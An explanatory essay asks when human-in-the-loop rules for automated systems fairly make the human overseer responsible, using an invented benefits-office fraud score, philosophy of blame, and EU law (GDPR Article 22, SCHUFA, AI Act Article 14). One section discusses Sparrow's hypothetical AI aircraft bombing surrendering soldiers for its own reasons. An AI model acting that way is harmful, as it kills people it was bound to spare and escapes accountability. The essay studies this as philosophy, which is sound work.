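# Human-in-the-loop requirements: why they are proposed and when they are unfair to the human

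## What a human in the loop is, and what it takes to be responsible

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a person, here called the overseer, must take part in what an automated system does, by approving its output, watching it run or taking over when it fails. Such rules cover systems that assess credit, screen job applicants and drive cars. They are meant to catch the machine's errors and to ensure that someone can answer for any that get through. The second purpose raises a question of fairness, because the overseer may have to answer for an error they had no real chance to prevent.

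In an invented case, a benefits office uses a system that gives every claimant a fraud risk score between 0 and 100. The office's rules require a caseworker to approve the score before a payment is stopped. A caseworker approves one claimant's score of 91, and the payment stops. The score is wrong because the system has attached another person's wages to the claimant's file. The claimant falls behind on the rent and complains, and the office finds the caseworker's name on the approval.

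We can't tell from the case as described whether she is responsible, because it leaves out what she could see besides the number, how long she had, and what would have happened if she had refused.

### In, on and out of the loop

The caseworker is a human in the loop, because the system's output has no effect until she acts. If the office let the system stop payments by itself, while she watched a list of the stops and could reverse any she doubted, she would be a human on the loop. If nobody looked at the stops, the human would be out of the loop. The difference is clearest when the caseworker does nothing, because she is ill or her inbox is full. A payment that the system has picked out to stop then continues if she is in the loop, but stops if she is on it.

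Usage varies. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe the human in the loop more loosely, as someone actively integrated into the system's operation. They also mention a "human in command", who determines how the system works at a high level. According to the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), "in the loop" began as an engineering term for a person who could halt a system, and policymakers adopted "on the loop" to move people further away from it. The essay offers no evidence about anyone's motives, but an overseer on the loop is further from the system, because she has to notice a problem before she can act, while an overseer in the loop at least has each case put in front of her.

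### Three grades of human input

An overseer in the loop may still have very little to contribute. Chiodo and colleagues therefore grade arrangements by what the human's input can do to the result. (They take the grades from computability theory, with the human in the place of an "oracle" that a machine consults in mid-calculation.)

Their example is a route planner. In *trivial monitoring*, the driver enters a start and a destination, the planner gives one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it. In an *endpoint action*, the planner offers several routes, such as the fastest, the most fuel-efficient and one that regularly passes fuel stations, and the driver picks one. In an *involved interaction*, the driver tells the planner that she wants to visit her sibling. The planner asks when she is travelling, what she needs to bring and whether anyone is coming along, and uses her answers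 to decide what to do next. It may suggest taking the train, or going on a day closer to the sibling's birthday.

To count as endpoint action rather than trivial monitoring, a human's different answers must lead the system to different outputs. By stipulation, "no output" is not one of these, so a caseworker who can only approve or refuse is a trivial monitor, even though nothing happens without her. Chiodo and colleagues match trivial monitoring with the human on the loop, yet the driver in their own example has to accept the route before it has any effect. It is safer to separate what a human's act can change from when she acts, which determines whether she is in or on the loop.

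"Trivial" is also a harsh word for it. A refusal would have kept the claimant's rent paid, and Chiodo and colleagues grant that a human who can halt a process may have a crucial safety role. But the caseworker cannot correct the score or choose a lighter measure. The office could give her an endpoint action by letting her choose between stopping the payment, reducing it and asking the claimant for payslips. The interaction would be involved if the system asked her whether the employer on the wage record matched the one in the file, recalculated the score from her reply and went on to further questions.

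Some designs give the human a smaller role than they appear to. A system can query a human and then not use the answers, or query only for what it could have computed without them. An overseer with a real choice at the end can be reduced to trivial monitoring by looking only at the score, since a machine could apply a cut-off just as well. Other choices are impossible in practice. Twenty yes-or-no questions in a row are computationally equivalent to a single choice among 2<sup>20</sup> (over a million) options, but no caseworker could choose among that many options at once.

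Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives the human more chances to catch an error before it does harm. They also argue that such interaction makes it harder to establish afterwards who contributed what, because each answer alters the next question and each question alters how the human sees the case. They call this trade-off unavoidable, even where the operator keeps logs. That claim is probably too strong for a benefits office, where an investigator could often re-run a dozen logged questions with one answer changed, but it is more convincing for a long exchange with a language model.

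### Blameworthiness, answerability and liability

"Responsible" has several meanings, which are easy to confuse in arguments about overseers. A person can cause a harm without being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. A person can also be responsible for a task or duty that comes with a job, which *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) calls role-responsibility. The caseworker is responsible in both of these senses, because her approval helped to cause the stop and checking scores was her job, but neither fact shows that she deserves blame or punishment for it.

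The human in the loop may be blameworthy, answerable or liable. She is blameworthy if she deserves blame, such as resentment or a demand for an apology. She is answerable if she owes an explanation and a response. (Philosophers also use "answerability" in several more technical senses, which aren't needed here.) She is liable if she owes a legal penalty or compensation.

A person can be responsible in one of these ways without being responsible in another. Suppose the screen showed the caseworker only the number, and she had every reason to trust it. The claimant may still fairly ask her why she approved, and she owes an answer, even if it is that the office gave her nothing else to go on. She is answerable but not blameworthy. Suppose instead that she noticed the wages belonged to someone else and approved anyway, to clear her queue, but a colleague restored the payment within the hour and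 the claimant lost nothing. She deserves blame but would probably owe no damages, because negligence, as Porter and colleagues describe it, requires a breach of a duty of care that causes harm.

A person or organisation can also be liable without being to blame. A statute could fine whoever signs a wrongful stop, whatever that person knew or intended. Lawyers call this strict liability, and it is common in regulatory offences. Under vicarious liability, the office may have to pay for its caseworker's negligence even if no manager did anything wrong. A good argument for asking the overseer to explain herself is therefore not enough to justify making her pay, still less blaming her.

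### The control condition and the knowledge condition

Philosophers usually set two conditions on blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes meeting both as necessary and sufficient for moral responsibility. A person meets the control condition if she had adequate control over what she did. She meets the knowledge condition (the "epistemic condition" of the title) if she was aware enough of what she was doing and of its consequences. A person who fails either condition has an excuse, which blocks blame even though the act was wrong.

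Under the control condition, an overseer is not responsible for an outcome they could not have affected. If the office's computer stops the payment at midnight whether or not anyone approves, the caseworker is not to blame.

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt raised a well-known objection to tying blame to the ability to do otherwise. He imagined that Jones is considering some act, and that Black will make him do it if he shows any sign of holding back. Jones goes ahead for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. The same could happen in a benefits office if a fault made both the "approve" and "refuse" buttons stop a claimant's payment. Many people would blame a caseworker who, unaware of the fault, pressed "approve" to stop the payment because she disliked the claimant.

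Critics reply with a dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. If something already determines Jones's choice, those who think determinism rules out responsibility will not grant that Jones is responsible. If nothing does, Jones may have an alternative after all. We can judge the overseer's case without settling this dispute. Frankfurt's example concerns a man who acts for his own reasons, and at most it shows that a bad choice can deserve blame even when a better one would have changed nothing. It gives no ground for blaming a caseworker who pressed "refuse" and watched the payment stop anyway.

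The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the knowledge condition with a man, John, who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, or did not know that Mary was there, he does not seem blameworthy. To be blameworthy, he may need to be aware of as many as four things: what he is doing, its moral significance, its possible consequences, and the existence of an alternative. The caseworker knows that she is stopping a payment and that this may leave someone unable to pay the rent. She does not know whose wages they are, which is the fact that makes this stop wrong. If nobody has told her that she may refuse a score of 91, she is also unaware of an alternative.

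Philosophers disagree about how much a person has to know. On the strictest view, which Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy have defended, all blame traces back to a moment when the person consciously believed she was doing wrong. This view would excuse a great many people who do harm, which its defenders accept. A rival view, capacitarianism, holds that a person also meets the condition if she should and could have known, given the evidence, her abilities and the opportunity to think about it. The standard example is a mother who leaves her dog in a hot car during a school pick-up that is normally quick. A dispute at the school keeps her for hours, and she forgets the dog. She is unaware of what she is doing and bears the dog no ill will, but she still seems to be to blame.

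The should-and-could version suits overseers better, because their job is to notice errors. A caseworker who has the file open but never reads it can't excuse herself by saying she didn't know what was in it. Both conditions matter, however. The office can make noticing errors her duty by adding a line to her job description, but whether she could notice them depends on what is on the screen, how long she has and what she has learnt to look for.

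The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* notes that some philosophers treat knowledge as part of control. For overseers, it is more useful to separate the two, because a lack of knowledge and a lack of control have different remedies. A caseworker who has a working "refuse" button but can't see the wage record needs more information, while one who has the full file but whose button doesn't work needs a different system.

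Stanislav Petrov had both the knowledge to doubt a warning and the control to stop it from going further. In 1983 he served in the Soviet air defence forces, where his job was to alert the leadership if the data pointed to a nuclear attack. When alarms came in, he correctly judged that the system was malfunctioning. The Carnegie Council essay credits his grasp of the limits of machine analysis and stresses that he had 30 minutes to decide.

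### When the excuse fails

Neither excuse works for a person who caused her own ignorance or loss of control. John's excuse is weaker if he threw away the operating booklet unread, or ignored a sign above the button warning that it starts the treadmill. The philosopher Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for an earlier act or omission like this that leaves a person ignorant later. Similarly, someone who freely drinks until she no longer knows or controls what she is doing may still be to blame for what she does. Philosophers call this tracing the blame back to the earlier choice.

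The caseworker therefore loses her excuse if she skipped the training session on mismatched wage records, or if she gave up the chance to refuse any scores by setting her screen to approve them in bulk. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it more intuitive that foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough, so she need not have foreseen this particular claimant's arrears. Similarly, a teacher who skips her preparation need not have predicted which question she would get wrong. Philosophers also disagree about whether the caseworker must actually have foreseen the harm or only been in a position to foresee it.

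Zimmerman, Rosen and Levy argue that blame may have to be traced back further. If she skipped the session without realising that it mattered, she was already acting from ignorance, and blame has to be traced to a still earlier choice that she knew to be wrong, if there was one. Others reject tracing altogether and would blame her for missing the session and for the foreseeable results of missing it, rather than for the approval. All of these views base blame on something she did, but if the office cancelled the training, she did not cause her own ignorance.

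Policymakers want human-in-the-loop requirements partly to avoid a "responsibility gap", a harm for which no person seems fairly to blame. Such a requirement reliably identifies a person who had a duty, but Porter and colleagues insist that this does not settle who is liable or to blame. They add that a duty should be practically achievable with the abilities and support the person has, and they give instant takeover of a self-driving vehicle as an expectation that fails this test. An office can make a caseworker responsible for checking scores by writing it into her contract, but to give her control and knowledge, someone still has to make the "refuse" button work and put the wage record on her screen.

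## Why policies put a human in the loop

Matthias named the gap in *The responsibility gap* (2004), arguing that machines that learn will cause harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed. He started with how people assign blame for ordinary machines. If someone burns down his house with a candle that works as it should, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The difference is who has control. Users learn what a device will do from its operating manual, or from common knowledge in the case of a candle, and this transfers control from the maker to them. The manufacturer remains responsible for an explosion because a candle user doesn't expect to have to manage one.

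Sometimes neither the operator nor the programmer has control. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician or anyone else, and society bears the cost. Matthias then supposes that the vehicle steers itself and learns, storing an image of each stretch of ground it crosses with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and using these to avoid difficult ground. If this vehicle falls into a hole, no operator will have steered it there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle was relying on data it had gathered after landing.

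The argument runs as follows:

1. We can fairly blame a person for what a machine does only if that person knew the relevant facts and had control over the machine.
2. What a learning machine does depends partly on what it has picked up in use, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it.
3. Such a machine will therefore sometimes cause a harm that neither of them could have foreseen or prevented.
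4. We can't fairly blame either of them for that harm.

We can conclude that nobody is to blame only if the machine isn't to blame either. Kneer and Christen (2023) include this premise when they set out the argument in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*.

Matthias supports the claim about prediction and control with a short history of programming. Someone who writes every line of a program can find and correct every error in it. A neural network stores what it has learnt as numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only test it and watch what it does. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, often while it is already in use, and errors are then part of how it works. For example, the lifts in an office tower have to keep adapting to the building's traffic. If an executive waits half an hour for a lift and misses a meeting, the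 manufacturer could not have predicted that particular delay, and could not have ruled out all such delays without stopping the lifts from learning.

But the manufacturer did know that the lifts would sometimes make mistakes. Matthias replies that statistics are no guarantee against errors and so don't help settle who is responsible. He seems to dismiss the point too quickly, and he partly concedes it when he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. His argument excuses people from blame for the particular error, but not for putting the machine into use if doing so was careless.

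### Sparrow's killer robots

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and surrendered. The system has not malfunctioned. It had reasons for the attack, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face a charge of war crimes, so Sparrow asks whom we should charge in this case.

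The programmer is to blame if the design was negligent. But if the makers warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, whoever deploys it accepts that risk. A system that learns and picks its own targets can also act in ways its programmers didn't expect, increasingly so as it becomes more autonomous. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

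Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible for deaths caused by autonomous weapons, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a barrage knows that some shells may land off target and answers for the deaths they cause. Sparrow accepts the comparison for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. He thinks it fails for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's order does not determine whom it attacks.

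Sparrow holds that we can blame a machine only if we could punish it, and that punishment has to make it suffer. The suffering must be real enough that we would feel remorse if the machine turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would count as a moral person, so sending it to war would no longer avoid the loss of soldiers. Sparrow compares the weapons we are likely to get with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be responsible.

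He adds the premise that an army may kill in war only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

This argument is weakest in what it says about the commander. Sparrow admits that it remains somewhat mysterious how an autonomous weapon "could" choose differently. An officer who sends out a weapon knowing that it may attack people who have surrendered has foreseen the general kind of harm, and on many accounts of blame that is enough to make the officer blameworthy. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides a way to settle who is responsible. Still, the officer would be to blame for deploying the weapon, which may be a much smaller wrong than ordering the massacre.

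### How a human is meant to close the gap

A rule that a person must approve each strike or each stopped payment looks like a direct answer to both philosophers, but the idea is older than their papers. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation which said that a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable. According to Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, some people similarly see the European right to human intervention in automated decisions as an attempt to preserve human agency and accountability.

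Such a rule requires a person to approve every output so that, whenever an output does harm, the person who approved it can be blamed.

The step from "a person approved it" to "a person is to blame for it" needs proof. The caseworker's approval does not show that she had control and knowledge, which are exactly what Matthias says makers and operators lack. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, raises a similar objection to closing the gap by law. He calls a legal framework of liability a workaround that smacks of arbitrariness, because it assigns the responsibility without showing that anyone has earned it. (His own proposal is that computing professionals should take responsibility for their systems even when they are not to blame.)

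An overseer in the loop does have one advantage over the maker, though, because she sees the system's output before it takes effect and doesn't have to predict it. The caseworker can't predict tomorrow's scores, but she could compare today's 91 with the wage record. Requiring a human can therefore close the gap if that person can check the output independently of the system and has the time and authority to reject it. Otherwise, the requirement only attaches a person's name to the decision, and the gap remains.

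Matthias considered this solution and rejected it in a footnote. He wrote that if a machine diagnosed lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist, having a human expert verify each diagnosis would be the "trivial solution", but if the expert were available, nobody would need the machine. That is true of the rural clinic but not of a benefits office, which already has caseworkers and uses the system to process more claims. The office saves time only if its caseworkers make fewer checks, and the fewer they make, the weaker the grounds for blaming them. Matthias makes a better objection in his conclusion, that nobody can supervise a machine that has more information than its supervisor, such as a car's navigation computer, or one that works too fast and with too many variables, such as the controller of 16 lifts in a 90-floor building.

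Sparrow accepts that having a human approve every lethal decision would avoid his dilemma in the short to medium term. He doubts this arrangement would last, because air combat is becoming too fast for human decisions and because an enemy can attack the communications link between the weapon and its overseer. He adds that a pilot may make the final decision and still depend on a computer that analyses the radar data and marks each object as friend or foe. If the computer marks a friendly aircraft as hostile and the pilot approves shooting it down, whether he is to blame depends on what else he could have seen.

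### Nine roles for the human

Policymakers may want a human in the loop for reasons unrelated to blame. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, note that more than forty government policies in the United States require human oversight or involvement in automated decisions, and complain that policymakers rarely say what the human is for. The usual mistake, they write, is to notice something that algorithms do badly and add a human to do it, without asking how the two will work together. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", from "men are better at, machines are better at".

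They distinguish nine roles, and one person may have several of them at once. The right-hand column applies each to the benefits office.

| Role | What the human is there for | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix errors, allow for circumstances and counter bias | Spots another person's wages in the file |
| Resilience | To take over or shut the system down in an emergency | Halts all stops after a data failure |
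| Justificatory | To give reasons for a decision | Explains the stop to the claimant |
| Dignitary | To treat the person affected as a person | Hears the claimant out before deciding |
| Accountability | To carry liability or censure | Signs the approval |
| Stand-in | To show that something has been done, or to represent human values | Appears in the office's report as "human review" |
| Friction | To slow decisions down | Makes every stop wait until she reaches it |
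| Warm body | To keep a job in existence | Keeps her post |
| Interface | To connect the system with its users | Helps claimants to use the online form |

Unions and labour advocates in the United States want human-in-the-loop provisions in law to protect against job losses, according to the Social Science Research Council.

In the argument about blame, people most easily confuse the human's role in catching errors with the role of bearing liability. Michigan shows why a state might want a person to catch errors. Its unemployment insurance agency used a system called MIDAS, which flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that they often didn't check. If they failed to reply, it began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit later found 93 per cent of these findings were wrong, compared with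 44 per cent where a human had reviewed the case. The reviewers probably prevented some injustice, though the cases they saw may have differed from the rest. Human review did not solve the problem, since almost half of the reviewed fraud findings were still wrong.

A human in the loop may also be there to bear liability. Crootof and colleagues think a person can legitimately have this role if she has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. Their example is a physician whose software only gives her information to consider. But organisations can also give the role to someone with no real authority. Crootof and colleagues call such a person a "liability sponge", a term they borrow from M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang. The idea is close to Elish's "moral crumple zone".

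The caseworker can catch errors only if she has the wage record, enough time to read it and a "refuse" button that works, but her signature is enough to make her liable. The same person is often expected both to catch errors and to bear liability because, as Crootof and colleagues observe, the person supervising a system is often the last one who can affect the outcome.

An office can therefore add her for one role and judge her by another. Suppose it added her for friction, after an earlier version of the system stopped thousands of payments overnight. That job requires only a button and a daily limit, and the office gives her nothing else. When the wrong score of 91 gets through, an investigator asks why she failed to notice that the wages belonged to someone else. She did the job she was given, but the investigator is judging her by one she never had the means to do. An office can also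 make the opposite mistake, excusing her as a mere formality when she approves without reading, even though it gave her the whole file and an hour for each case.

### The case for requiring a human

People harmed by a decision deserve an answer from someone. Sparrow bases this claim on respect. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone being responsible treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. A claimant who can't pay the rent has a similar, though less serious, complaint. This is a strong argument for having an overseer who must answer to the people harmed, but not for blaming that overseer. It also requires the office to give the caseworker reasons she can pass on.

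Naming a responsible person also gives that person a reason to take care. Goetze writes that, besides providing catharsis and retribution, blame shows wrongdoers that they behaved badly and pushes them to do better. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, warn that if the people who design, regulate and operate a system can legitimately escape blame, they have less incentive to keep it safe. But this is a reason to place blame where more care would help. Blame can lead a caseworker to check a wage record more carefully if she can see it. If she can't, she can protect herself only by refusing every score, which makes the system useless. And if the office can pass the blame to her, it has less reason to fix how the system matches wages to files.

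Another worry is that companies and agencies will blame the machine. Kneer and Christen tested how people respond to a case like Sparrow's, recruiting 398 people in the United States, Japan and Germany and keeping 307 after exclusions. Each participant read about an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers, flown by either an experienced human pilot or an autonomous system, and rated on a seven-point scale how responsible the pilot and the general who sent the aircraft were. Participants were quite willing to hold the autonomous system morally responsible, and they partly excused humans who used such a system. These are judgements about a brief story by people with no stake in it, but they suggest that people would sympathise with an organisation that blamed its algorithm. Requiring a person to sign makes that excuse harder to use, but it also lets the organisation blame the person who signed.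 Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and a caseworker's signature does little towards that.

A final argument is that a person should make some decisions whether or not anything goes wrong. Crootof and colleagues describe a strong version, in which automating an important decision reduces the person it affects to their data, and a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. They find a weaker version more palatable, in which what matters is what the human does, such as listening to the claimant's side or considering unusual circumstances. The weaker version is more convincing, since a claimant gains little respect from a human who presses "approve" without reading her file. Crootof and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although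 the source of the data had a much larger effect. The argument supports giving the caseworker a real decision to make, even if there were no responsibility gap.

### Whether there is a gap to close

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four separate gaps, and think Matthias and Sparrow see only part of the problem. Requiring a human in the loop helps with each gap to a different extent.

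The *culpability gap* is the one Matthias described. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that it existed before learning machines. Large bureaucracies and companies have long caused harms that many people contributed to a little but nobody was clearly to blame for. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. A human in the loop can help close this gap if she has control and knowledge, but otherwise she is just another contributor who is not clearly to blame.

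A *moral accountability gap* exists when people can't explain their own decisions to one another. For example, a doctor might use an opaque system to make a diagnosis and be unable to tell the patient the reasons for it. Requiring a human in the loop wouldn't help, because she is already in it. She needs a system whose reasoning she can follow, or enough evidence of her own to justify the diagnosis without it.

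The *public accountability gap* arises when citizens can't get an explanation from a public agency. When agencies bring in digital systems, much of the caseworkers' discretion moves to programmers and data analysts, often in private companies. Some American states hired contractors to run their welfare systems, and those contractors could not or would not explain why the systems had failed. A rule that a caseworker must approve each decision to stop benefits directs claimants to someone who has lost much of that discretion.

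The *active responsibility gap* concerns future harm. It arises when the people who design or use a system are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent that harm. For example, a manager may believe that the bad effects of her product are not her concern. Requiring an overseer gives one person a clear duty to look for harm, but it may also encourage the manager to think that safety is now the overseer's job.

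Other philosophers think a gap in blame is tolerable. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller observe that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts that nobody is to blame. They would accept the same of AI, provided that it lowers the overall risk, keeps the risk to each person as small as possible and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that we know what reasonable care is for bridges, but that this is still disputed for AI. If Simpson and Müller are right, a policy should require a human only where she makes harm less likely, not to ensure that someone can be blamed.

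Some deny that there is a responsibility gap. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, counts Peter Königs among those who hold that responsibility still lies with the humans involved. One defence of this view is that some harms are nobody's fault, so having no one to blame for them is not a gap. For example, a careful driver within the speed limit is not to blame for hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road. Another defence is that blame requires less control. Johannes Himmelreich and Sebastian Köhler distinguish strong control, which is full and direct, from weak control, which may be partial or indirect. Khomkhunsorn argues that weak control is enough for blame, and that Matthias finds a gap only because he demands strong control.

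If the deniers are right, policymakers don't need an overseer to have someone to blame. They can blame the people who built the system or chose to use it, unless the harm was nobody's fault. But a lower standard of control applies to the caseworker too. Her "refuse" button gives her partial control, so her excuse would have to rest on what she could not know. Khomkhunsorn sets knowledge aside, arguing that people who put AI into risky settings should foresee the risk. That is fair to the office that bought the system, but less fair to the caseworker, who did not choose it and may never have heard how often it goes wrong.

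In 2016 John Danaher described a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a serious harm but a machine caused it and there may be nobody who deserves punishment. As Kneer and Christen explain, he feared that people would then blame the wrong person. Any overseer is at risk of this, because overseers are easy to find and their names are on the form. But in 2022 he argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs someone, and leaving them to a machine could spare people the heavy burden of having made them. On this view, requiring a doctor to approve a machine's decision about which of two patients gets the last ventilator might hurt the doctor and help neither patient, though the family of the patient who dies may still want a person to explain it to them. The argument does not extend to the benefits office, because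 the choice about the claimant's payment was not tragic. It had a right answer, which anyone could have found by looking at the wage record.

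## What the law asks of the human, and whom it binds

Most laws that require human oversight place the duty on the organisation that builds or uses the system. They set out what the overseer must be able to do, but usually not what happens to her if harm follows. That depends on older and more general law, such as negligence, criminal law and employment law, which can apply to her whether or not human oversight was required.

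### Europe's limit on automated decisions

The main European rule now in force is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers decisions about people made with their personal data. It gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on her or affects her to a similar degree. The right does not apply if a contract makes the decision necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Even then, she can give her view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

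These duties fall on the "controller", the body that decides why and how the data is used. In our example, this is the benefits office, not the caseworker. Stopping a payment has legal effects, so Article 22 applies unless the caseworker's approval keeps the decision from being "solely" automated. Under the 2018 European guidelines that Chiodo and colleagues cite, oversight should be "meaningful" and carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

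The leading judgment is *Case C‑634/21* (2023) of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), usually called SCHUFA after the private German agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned a woman down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

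The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, and that the score affected the woman significantly, since the German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court warned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the lender's decision, and the lender generally could not explain the score because it had not calculated it. The data protection lawyer Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply now falls on the credit agency as well as the lender.

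The Court relied on how often a low score led to a refusal. Chiodo and colleagues say the decision depended on a human at the lender who considered nothing but the score, but the Court's reasoning doesn't mention such a person. If a bank employee reads every file carefully but still follows the score nearly every time, her care does not take the score outside Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) read the judgment similarly in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, concluding that a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise.

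The ruling's effect is less clear for an office that both calculates the scores and acts on them. The Court was worried about a gap between two organisations, whereas the benefits office has all the information itself. Still, if its caseworkers approve 98 of every 100 high scores, a claimant could argue that the system is really making the decisions. The office would reply that the caseworker made the decision in this case. The better the office proves this, the stronger the evidence that she is to blame, and Article 22 contains no penalty or protection for her.

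### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act covers the overseer in more detail. It imposes special duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops and supplies the system, and others on the deployer, which uses it. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The table shows how these apply to the benefits office.

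| What the overseer must be able to do | In the benefits office | What it gives her |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies | Know that it sometimes attaches wages to the wrong file | Knowledge |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output | Remember that a score of 91 may be wrong | Knowledge |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether 91 means a 91 per cent chance of fraud or only a high rank | Knowledge |
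| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Keep the payment going despite the score | Control |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt all stops after a data failure | Control |

The list is close to the two conditions for blame, but it doesn't mention the time the caseworker needs or clearly entitle her to the evidence she needs from outside the system, such as the wage record. The provider also has to enable her only "as appropriate and proportionate".

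Article 26 also requires the deployer to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Laux and Ruschemeier). A court could read "support" to include enough time and access to the wage record, but neither is written in the text.

Article 14 generally requires only a human on the loop who can override or stop the system, rather than a human in the loop. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match in these areas can lead to someone being detained.

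The Act doesn't define "effective" oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, would judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that test, an office could not comply just by producing a signature for every stopped payment. Chiodo and colleagues argue that "effective" rules out trivial monitoring, in which the human can only let the system proceed or halt it. Their reading fits the purpose of Article 14, but a provider could answer that the article mentions a "stop" button and that stopping the system prevents harm in some settings.

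None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the postponement covers stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new dates. Duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits, start on 2 December 2027. Duties for systems under product safety laws, such as those on medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Until its duties start, an office that gives its caseworkers no training and no authority to refuse a score does not breach Article 14 or Article 26, though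 it may still breach the GDPR.

### What the automation-bias clause demands

Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found nothing in its drafting history to explain why it names only this one. Read literally, the clause doesn't require anyone to reduce the bias or check whether an overseer has given in to it, so a provider might think a warning in the manual is enough.

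Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading. They argue that the measures have to work because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. This is persuasive, since a caseworker can know about automation bias and still approve a wrong score at the end of a long day. But no court will have reason to rule on the question before the duties apply.

Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the clause puts the duty only on the provider, although the deployer can also do something about the bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the overseer's workload, training and working conditions, which research also links to automation bias. For example, the supplier of the benefits system could put a warning next to every score while the office gave each caseworker 200 scores a day. They would therefore interpret Article 26 together with Article 14, so that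 deployers also have to address the causes they control. They call this interpretation plausible, but Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias.

Proving a breach would be difficult. A single wrong approval doesn't prove automation bias, because the caseworker might have misread the file or reached the same conclusion on her own. Psychologists normally establish a bias through experiments with many observations, and repeating a workplace's decisions as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who review working conditions, including the time stamps on decisions. If the time stamps show that the caseworker approved each score in four seconds, an expert might conclude that the office overloaded her, but the office could use them against her and conclude that she didn't read the files.

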